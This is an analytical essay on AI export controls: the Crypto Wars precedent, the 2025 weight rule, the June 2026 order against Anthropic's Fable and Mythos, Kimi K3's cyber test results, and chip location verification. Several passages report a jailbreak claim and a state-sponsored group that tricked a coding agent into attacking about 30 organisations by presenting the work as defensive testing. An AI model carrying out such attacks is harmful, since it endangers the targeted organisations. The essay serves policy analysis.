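A month after finishing the thesis, Leung co-wrote the article advising Washington not to rely on export controls. This advice is consistent with the thesis, since one can expect a government to do something and still think it unwise. The article opens with the complaint that officials were defaulting to old tools, as the thesis's model would predict.

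The two works disagree about whether controls succeed. The thesis predicts that the state will become more able, as well as more inclined, to control AI. The article argues that software escapes export controls, that leading companies have global interests, and that the government now depends on these companies. If the article is right, the state may pass more rules without gaining much control over AI software.

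The cryptography case supports the article here. The government wanted to control encryption and had ample legal power to do so, but it still gave up most of its controls. Leung herself concludes that the firms won that dispute. Her model explains why a conflict occurs but does little to predict who will win, which is what anyone deciding whether to impose a control most needs to know. The two works can be reconciled, because a state could gain real power over AI by controlling chip-making machines even if its rules on software achieved little. The article allows for this but treats export controls as a niche tool.

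The three academics' proposals for better science teaching and faster visas may be sensible. But if security officials have turned to export controls for one technology after another, these proposals are unlikely to persuade them to stop. In the 1990s, officials gave way only after years of pressure.

### Mistakes in the history

Several of these arguments rest on an account of the Crypto Wars that is wrong in places. Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit never reached the Supreme Court, but the thesis says it went there and was then "indefinitely postponed". The thesis also wrongly places the NSA's weak random-number generator in the SHA-3 standard, though this makes no difference to the argument.

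The mistake about Bernstein matters more. Researchers had won looser rules and a promise not to enforce some of them, but Leung takes his case as a sign that they had won the right to publish. Anyone who relied on the thesis would overestimate how firmly the courts would protect people who publish AI research. But correcting the mistake strengthens the prediction that researchers will lose influence, since it removes one of their largest apparent victories.

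The thesis also oversimplifies the history of the Data Encryption Standard. It says that the NSA had IBM weaken the algorithm by cutting the key by more than half and altering the S-boxes, and it later counts the standard among the agency's efforts to promote weak encryption. By the NSA's account, it got the key cut only from 64 bits to 56, and the S-boxes strengthened the algorithm. That makes the episode an example of cooperation between the state and a firm as well as of conflict, and the model can account for both.

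The thesis reports that studies "cited" hundreds of millions of dollars in sales lost to foreign competitors. The article published a month later makes the firmer claim that the controls "caused" these losses, although nobody had measured the losses well enough to support it.

The cryptography appendix by Fischer and colleagues repeats the thesis's errors about Bernstein and SHA-3 in almost the same words, so its agreement with the thesis adds no independent support. The same people appear throughout this work. Allan Dafoe, an Oxford political scientist, co-wrote the 2018 report, the 2019 article and the 2021 review, and examined Leung's thesis. Flynn also co-wrote the 2018 report. Colleagues who read each other's drafts can improve them but may also pass on mistakes.

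### What one case or three can support

The encryption case shows that a powerful state can fail to keep privately made software from spreading, even with broad legal powers and a leading domestic industry. Estimating how often states fail would take more than one case, and would require evidence about other technologies, including those that a government restricted successfully.

Three cases are better than one, but these share a selection bias because each technology grew important enough for people to write its history. If a government had suppressed a promising technology early, there would be no large industry to study, and the technology would not be among the cases. All three are also American, so they provide little evidence about how a state behaves when it has more direct power over its companies, as China does.

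The test also favored the model. Leung decided both what counted as a match and which relationships were irrelevant to a case. With three cases and three extra factors to explain the exceptions, the model could fit almost any result. Leung acknowledges some of these limits, calling the evidence on public concern inconclusive and the cases too few to test whether a technology's origins have the wider effects the thesis suggests.

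History is more useful for explaining why a control failed than for predicting how often controls will fail. Encryption software escaped the controls because one copy could supply everyone, foreign firms could make substitutes, and users had to run it themselves. Each condition can hold for some parts of AI but not others, and an analyst can check them directly. Flynn did this for chip-making machines, without needing a historical precedent, by counting the suppliers and asking how hard the machines would be to copy.

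## Export controls on AI models: downloadable files, hosted access and foreign substitutes

Encryption programs had to run on the user's own computer, but people can use an AI model without having a copy of it. A developer can release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The developer can instead keep the weights secret but install copies on guarded servers, including servers in other countries. Or it can keep the weights where they are and let customers send questions over the internet, which is called hosted access. A government's power over the model depends heavily on which option the developer chooses.

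| | What leaves the country | When a government can stop it | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | A complete copy, for anyone | Before publication | No |
| Closed weights on servers abroad | A complete copy, under guard | Before the transfer | Yes, unless someone steals a copy |
| Hosted access | Answers to questions | At any time | Yes, except for answers already given |

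Open weights are the closest match to the encryption software of the 1990s. Once published, they cannot be recalled, just as PGP could not be once it was on foreign bulletin boards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives this as the reason open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions. The match is imperfect because a large model needs expensive hardware, while PGP ran on a home computer.

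### RAND's comparison

Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Vermeer argues that governments have found physical assets, such as enriched uranium, far easier to control than nonphysical ones, such as knowledge and software. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on materials, tests and missiles. Secrecy helped, but leaked secrets could not be recovered, and a determined country could work out the science for itself. Vermeer considers encryption the only one of the four technologies with no physical asset that a government could usefully control. Encryption also took few resources to develop.

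Vermeer therefore advises policymakers to be wary of any policy that depends mainly on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. That is good advice about open weights, but it treats all weights the same. A firm that hosts a model can earn money from it for years without giving anyone a copy. The weights are nonphysical, but they are useless without a physical data centre.

Vermeer leaves open whether controls on AI will fail as the encryption controls did. If dangerous models need great resources and specialised equipment, something like the international system for controlling nuclear technology might work. If people can easily build them on general-purpose computers, aggressive controls could do more harm than good, and agreement among researchers on safe practice might achieve more. Both situations can exist at once, since a model that only a few companies can build today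 may be much cheaper to build in a few years.

Vermeer also warns against policies that set national security against economic strength, and blames that conflict for much of the trouble over encryption. Evidence on the Clinton administration's retreat supports this view, since industry pressure was probably the main cause. A company that sells access to a valuable model worldwide has the same reason to object to export controls that Netscape had.

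### The 2025 rule on closed weights

The United States added AI model weights to its export control list in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses dual-use exports for the Commerce Department, made the change because it feared that advanced models would help people without specialist training develop chemical or biological weapons (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). It also expected the models to support powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

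The rule applied to the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations. A computer performing a quintillion (10¹⁸) operations a second would take a little over three years to reach that total. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (Wiley, 2025) explains that exporters needed a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. Officials would normally approve licences for 18 allied countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refuse them for everywhere else.

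Under the main exception, companies based in the United States or in those 18 places could move weights to their own operations almost anywhere without a licence, but not to Macau or to countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule therefore mainly restricted transfers of weights to companies based in other countries. It also covered some models made abroad, if their developers trained them in data centres containing controlled American chips.

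Open-weight models were exempt, however much computation had gone into them, because the Bureau of Industry and Security judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. According to its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt. Controlling them would have achieved little, since anyone could download a better model.

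This second exemption was in effect an availability test, which officials had largely refused to apply to encryption, and it meant that each advance in open-weight models would release more closed models from control. The first exemption resembled the encryption rule of January 2000, which let people post source code freely but still required companies to submit commercial products for review. In both cases the government gave up controlling material that was already public, but kept its controls on companies that held their code or model weights privately, because it could still influence them.

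The rule never took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told staff not to enforce it. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objects mainly that the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Both objections were partly about the rule's chip restrictions.

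The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed it in November 2026 and confirmed that nobody had ever enforced it. The rule therefore shows only that a licensing system for closed weights had too little political support to survive a change of president, not whether such a system would succeed.

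### The 10²⁶ threshold

The rule used training computation as a stand-in for a model's power. That became harder to defend in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting the later stages of training as well as the first. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as adding that many of them "used considerably less".

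So the 2025 rule, had it survived, would have left most of that year's models from a leading American developer uncontrolled, though it might still have covered the most powerful ones. A reply to backslashN points out that "most" allows for exceptions, so Fable and Mythos, the models the government restricted in June 2026, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan's statement also excludes models that Anthropic had not released.

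A computation threshold for AI models would go out of date, as the 40-bit key limit did before it became useless. Officials needed to raise the key limit over time, but they would need to lower a computation threshold, because better training methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computation. If such improvements halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a threshold set in January 2025 would have to fall to a quarter of its original level by January 2027. Each reduction would also extend the controls to smaller developers, who could least afford to comply.

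The bureau seems to have expected to revise the threshold, since it announced that the controls would "initially" apply at 10²⁶. But the only part of the rule that adjusted automatically was the exemption for models weaker than the best open-weight one, and that exemption could only reduce the number of controlled models.

Companies have begun to discuss alternatives to counting operations. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss indicates how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it measures what the model has learned more directly than a count of operations does. But as Kaplan explains, it does not reflect the second stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A regulator who relied on loss alone could therefore miss a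 large part of what makes a model dangerous. Regulators could instead test each model's abilities, but this would bring back the problem of case-by-case review, in which a firm cannot know in advance what officials will allow.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The 2025 rule covered only model weights, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the use of models whose weights had not been transferred.

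Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a model for the general public, and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

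It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign customers from American ones, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Netscape had faced a milder version of this problem with its 128-bit browser, but the State Department had approved a way for it to check who was American. Anthropic had no approved procedure, and it had hundreds of millions of users.

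The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approved users were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, so the general public still had neither model.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models after reviewing the national security concerns and working with Anthropic, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began to return the next day. S&P Global (2026) calls the outcome a partial reversal, but Miller and Stanciuc both report that the controls ended for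 both models.

The department had dropped the licence requirement but still claimed the power to impose it. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to show the government new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company take part, and he answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The Clinton administration had similarly used export licences in 1996 to make firms promise "voluntary" key recovery. The June licence requirement may prove more important as a threat of this kind than for anything it achieved in its 18 days.

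### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards are supposed to prevent. The fullest account of the government's reasons came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, whom Rozenshtein quotes. Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable that made it possible to operate a cyber weapon. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed the control only after it refused.

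Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The government's letter had not explained the security concern, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

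Anthropic added that outside testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its release. None had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the model's abilities. The company expected that somebody eventually would, as with every model on the market. It relied on making jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to detect people who used them. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to require a recall.

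Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and Sacks was defending the administration. Outsiders could not tell who was right because neither side published the demonstration. Anthropic's strongest point is the comparison with other models. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, cutting off Fable did little to hinder foreign attackers. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with similar abilities. The comparison would matter less if officials believed the same technique could unlock far more dangerous abilities than those used in the demonstration.

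Some people suspected a political motive. The administration had already tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindicating the Pentagon's break with the company. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the model's risks, not on a phone call from Amazon. He said the assessments came from another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But he confirmed that the letter had not gone through the interagency review that licence applications receive.

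Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but that the process should be transparent, fair and set out in law. Encryption firms had made much the same complaint about licensing in the 1990s, when the State Department could refuse an export without giving reasons, though those firms received their refusals before they had shipped a product.

### Is access to a model an export?

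A person in Canada who asked Fable a question received a few paragraphs of text, while the model stayed on its servers. To defend the order in court, the government would have to show that this was an export, or that it had some other power to prevent it.

The letter cited two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in a regulation, lets the Commerce Department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about those services, but it could find no precedent for using that worry to require licences for every foreigner in every country.

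The case for calling access an export relies on the deemed-export rule, which covers the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary customers receive no such release, because they never see the weights, the design or the source code. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology is not alone a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

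The bureau had also concluded in three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software on someone else's servers was not an export, and companies had relied on those opinions ever since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau authority over remote access to controlled technology. Critics of the June order argued that Congress would have little need to grant a power the bureau already had. The bill is some evidence for their view but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt.

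The government's best answer may be to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a very large number of questions. A foreign laboratory could use it to acquire some of Fable's abilities without access to its weights. Harvard Law Review's counterargument is an analogy with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from object code, the version a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If that possibility does not make object code a release of technology, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers one.

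Rozenshtein suggested a different argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. An answer that explained how to build one might therefore count as technology, and the customer does receive the answer. This could justify a control on particular kinds of answer. It gives much weaker support for cutting off a Canadian lawyer who wants help with a contract, unless the company's filters are so poor that only a complete ban would work. The letter did not make this argument, and it named the models rather than any type of answer.

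The case for the order was strongest for Anthropic's own foreign employees, because some of them could work directly with the weights. But applying it to them could have backfired by locking out researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

Sanctions law is another possible route, and the Treasury has already used it to restrict the supply of some cloud services to Russia. But the underlying statute bars the government from controlling "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify. This statutory limit is separate from the constitutional free-speech claims, which would arise under any of these laws.

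The order ended before any court ruled on these questions. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. A week later the department withdrew the restriction Legion was challenging. Phil Karn's lawsuit over the floppy disk had ended in much the same way, and backing down before a ruling can leave a government free to use a legally doubtful power again.

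### How long a shutdown can last

The June case shows that governments can stop some software. Within hours of a US government letter to Anthropic, every user lost access to Fable and Mythos, two of the world's most capable models. The letter worked because Anthropic had kept the weights and could switch the service off by itself. The government never had that power over PGP, or even over Netscape's browser once someone had copied it abroad.

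Hosting also lets the provider act against particular users. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group got Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations by falsely presenting the work as defensive testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and a few intrusions succeeded. The campaign supports the government's fear of foreign misuse. It also shows that a company can sometimes find offenders by watching how customers use its service, which a developer cannot do when people run the weights on their own machines.

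Stopping access for 18 days is much easier than stopping it for years. The encryption controls lasted partly because firms could keep selling weakened products, whereas the June order allowed no trade in Fable. Three days after the order began, Rozenshtein wrote that the government had its own reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. That may explain the quick settlement, but Anthropic may also have satisfied officials about its safeguards.

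A longer ban would have needed a better way to separate Americans from foreigners. Anthropic might have checked users' nationalities and reopened the models to Americans, which would have reduced domestic opposition. Foreigners could then have borrowed American accounts, as they once downloaded browsers from servers meant for Americans. Unlike a downloaded browser, though, a borrowed account leaves records, and the provider can close it.

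Customers abroad have now seen that their access depends on the US government. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access to the models without warning and, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, had no contractual remedy. Foreign buyers refused the Clipper chip because the US government held its keys. Today's customers have a similar reason to be wary of a model that the US government can switch off, although many will accept the risk if nothing else is as good.

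### Kimi K3 and other substitutes

On 16 July 2026, just over two weeks after the controls ended, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, and Moonshot planned to publish all of them by 27 July. Kimi K3 was not a response to the June order, since a company cannot train a model of that size in a month. But it indicates what customers or attackers could have used instead if the order had lasted.

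The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks and published the results on 23 July. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web pages' programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Another test simulates a company's network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski report these figures:

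| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities leading to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

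The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. An ordinary customer would have got less help from these models, so the practical gap is smaller than the table suggests, at least for an attacker who cannot get past the safeguards. The overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability is also uncertain because it rests on a single set of 41 tasks.

Whether Kimi K3 is a good enough substitute depends on the task. Judging by the 41 failures, it would not have helped an attacker who needed a working attack on an up-to-date browser. An attacker on a poorly defended company network might accept one success in ten, because a computer can keep trying. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 65 percent of the time. But one success in ten trials is weak evidence for that rate, and repeated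 attempts give a defender more chances to notice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

A control on the best American models could therefore delay the most difficult attacks while doing little about simpler ones. The length of the delay depends on how fast other models catch up. The same British agency reported that in 18 months public models went from almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack to completing more than half of it, and that a full attempt cost about £65. If open-weight models follow at a similar pace, officials would gain months, whereas export controls delayed strong encryption for many foreign users by several years. A few months could still be valuable if software companies used them to fix the flaws that the most powerful models had found.

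Tests of a model's ability do not measure how many people have switched to it. Users of open-weight models are hard to count because they can run the models on private servers without telling the developer, and one download can serve a single researcher or an entire company. The 1990s surveys of foreign encryption products did not measure how many people had switched either. But even a substitute with few users can undermine a security control if the people the government most wants to stop can get it.

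The supply of substitutes for AI models is much more concentrated than it was for encryption, which people in 35 countries were producing by 1999. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of building a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run such models. They conclude that most other countries cannot realistically build their own, and recommend that these countries negotiate guaranteed access to foreign models and keep open-weight models in reserve.

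That reserve also has political risks, because the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies that could stop publishing new ones. They could not take back what they had already published, so a country that kept copies and had the computers to run them would lose only future improvements. The US government has no power over Moonshot comparable to the power it used on Anthropic. It can try to limit the chips such companies use for training, but it cannot order them to switch off a model already running on other people's machines.

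## Controls built into AI chips and the comparison with Clipper

Advanced AI models need far more computing power than PGP, which anyone with a home computer could run in 1991. To reach the 2025 rule's threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in four months of training, a developer would need nearly 10,000 chips that each performed a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second. Running a trained model takes much less computing power, but still more than most people own. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 1.4 trillion bytes of memory, almost 90 times what a laptop with 16 gigabytes can hold.

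A government that wants to control AI can control chips, which are physical objects. Inspectors can count them, and few firms can make advanced ones, as AI policy researchers had pointed out before 2023. Smuggling chips also achieves less than smuggling encryption software. One copy of PGP abroad could be duplicated for everyone, but a smuggled chip adds only its own computing power, so a control that stops half the smuggling still leaves a developer short of chips.

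Export controls do not keep every chip out of China. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that after 11 hours of questioning in Congress, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, admitted that some of its chips had ended up there, but said the company had not known. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are becoming less of a chokepoint because developers are learning to do more with fewer of them. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model at a far lower price than those of its American rivals. But it acknowledges that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power. More efficient methods also help developers who have plenty of chips, so a company that is short of them can still fall behind.

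### Checking where a chip is

Ordinary export controls lose track of a chip once it reaches its first buyer. Location verification would let someone check on it afterwards. One method works like this:

1. The chip holds a private key that never leaves it.
2. A "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.

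A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so an answer that comes back within 5 milliseconds came from no more than 500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could use this to confirm that a chip was not in China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point. A smuggler can only delay the answer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's private key and puts it in another device near the server, so the chip has to resist tampering, as the Clipper chip did.

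Whoever runs the server learns which chip answered and roughly where it is, but not who is using it or what they are computing. If a smuggler unplugs the chip, the answers stop and the registered owner has to explain why. But a chip that stays where it is registered can pass the check even when its user is in another country. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records that at the hearing on 3 December 2026 the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

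Nvidia already has a system of this kind. Its Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and estimates their location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software began as a tool for customers to monitor their own equipment. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia made it compulsory on 30 November 2026 for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States.

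### Reporting and limiting what a chip does

More ambitious proposals concern what a chip does. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes adding a small security processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could produce statements about the chip's past or future behaviour that outsiders could verify.

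For usage reporting, the processor would record agreed facts about the chip's work, such as how much computing it had done and which other chips it had worked with, and sign a summary. An inspector could compare summaries from many chips to see whether a developer had carried out a larger training run than it had declared, without needing the model or the customer's data. A detailed report could still reveal commercial secrets, depending on what the parties agreed to record.

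A chip that enforces limits would check a job against a set of rules before running it, or would work only while it had a valid operating licence. Governments could agree on the rules and require several governments to approve any change. This design would prevent violations, whereas location checks and usage reports let someone discover them and respond. The design would also give whoever issued the licences power over other people's machines.

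| Control | What it gives, and to whom | What a thief could do with the secret keys |
|---|---|---|
| Clipper | The content of calls, to police with legal authority | Decrypt calls |
| Location verification | A chip's approximate location, to its maker or a government | Make a smuggled chip appear to be elsewhere |
| Usage reporting | Agreed facts about a chip's work, to inspectors | Forge reports |
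| Enforced limits | Power to block some uses, to whoever sets the rules | Switch chips off, or free them from the rules |

None of the three chip controls needs a key that decrypts the customer's data, which is the largest difference from key escrow. But someone who misused enforced limits could do more harm than a thief with Clipper's keys, who could listen to calls but could not stop the telephones from working.

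### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to detect chip smuggling. The original bill, as congress.wiki reproduces it, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in every covered chip before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

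The June text, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, covers chips and computers for AI data centres that companies export or transfer between foreign owners. It sets out these steps:

- **Within 210 days:** The Commerce Department reports to Congress on possible security mechanisms and their costs.
- **Within a year:** It requires covered products to have a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.
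- **After two years:** It reports on stronger mechanisms, and has up to two more years to require them if it chooses.

The mechanism can be outside the chip. The department may accept periodic inspections, statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, or location checks using landmark servers. It may also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it.

Successive versions of the bill have required less. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the main deadline went from 180 days to a year, and that an owner with advance notice of an inspection could move incriminating equipment. Rehman is not a lawyer, but both points follow from the bill's text. The March version required the department to make companies report failed checks and signs of tampering, but the June version only allows it to.

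In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account. Its decision weeks later to impose tracking on overseas customers is strong evidence that tracking is feasible, at least when customers cooperate. It is less clear whether the software would withstand tampering by a customer.

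Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the act and two other chip bills to the defence bill. One of those two bills would ban sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months and address remote access. The other would restrict chip-making equipment. As of 4 December, the final text had not appeared and none of the three bills was law.

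### Nvidia's argument from Clipper

Nvidia brought Clipper into the debate in August 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a control allowing someone to disable a chip remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He called Clipper a policy and technical failure that undermined users' confidence and created central weaknesses for adversaries to exploit. He contrasted built-in controls with monitoring software that customers choose to install.

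Nvidia had a commercial interest in this argument because it sells chips worldwide, and customers who fear a hidden switch may buy from someone else. It had also fought chip legislation, and at the December hearing Senator Jim Banks accused it of spending $5 million to lobby against one of his earlier bills.

Reber's history is also inaccurate. He wrote that Clipper's flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with its software. The flaw Matt Blaze found threatened the government's access more than users' security. The 1997 experts' report on key recovery is a better precedent for Reber's warning.

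The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which supports the bill, replied that Nvidia was attacking something the bill did not contain. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware, but this overstates the protection. The June text does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, a geofence (which disables a chip outside a permitted area) or anything that seriously weakens a chip's security. But it leaves the department's other powers intact and does not forbid the department to use them to require such features. The later study of stronger mechanisms must also consider ways to prevent unauthorised use.

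The reply is still a good one for the act's own requirements, because finding a missing chip does not require the power to switch it off. Most of the equipment Reber listed as at risk, including medical scanners, cars and game consoles, would also be exempt, because the act covers only products designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's practice has moved closer to what the act's supporters want, since overseas neoclouds can no longer refuse Fleet Intelligence, although it is software rather than a hardware switch.

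### Secret design

The security of location verification rests on each chip's private key, so engineers can publish the method and invite others to attack it. Clipper, by contrast, needed a secret design.

Publication helps less with the enclosure and the security processor. Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial designs may not withstand attack by a determined government, because chip companies rush products to market and buyers can't easily judge their security. They favour open designs but acknowledge that a subtle back door could survive public review. Their examples are the Data Encryption Standard, which was once suspected of having a back door, and the random-number generator Dual EC, for which the evidence of one is much stronger.

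One proposal is that rival countries could design the parts together and make each other justify every choice. Alternatively, each side could supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors.

They would also have to trust the factory, which was a weak point for Clipper too. If inspectors took apart one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. That would help against someone who needs thousands of chips for secret training, but very little against a thief who might need to compromise only one chip to smuggle out a model.

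### A single point of failure

In a location system, each chip can keep its own private key, and the server needs only the matching public key, which can't be used to forge the chip's answers. The system therefore doesn't need a central list of secret keys like Clipper's. The record of chips and their owners would still be worth stealing, because a spy or thief could use it to find a country's most valuable computers.

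The software that answers location checks could itself contain mistakes. *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, raised this objection to the original bill. Later versions partly address it by allowing inspections instead.

The objection to Clipper applies fully to chips that enforce limits. An attacker who obtained the power to issue or withdraw licences might shut down data centres in many countries at once. Requiring several governments to approve each change would make this harder, much as Clipper split each key between two agencies. This requirement would not protect against a processor flaw that let an attacker bypass the approvals.

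### Foreign buyers and the H20

Chinese officials were suspicious of American chips before any law required tracking. In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to export the H20, a less powerful AI chip it had designed for China. CPO Magazine attributes the decision to intense personal lobbying by Huang. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that China's Cyberspace Administration soon summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a back door. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the regulators were also concerned about "tracking and positioning". Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature and published Reber's post in both English and Chinese.

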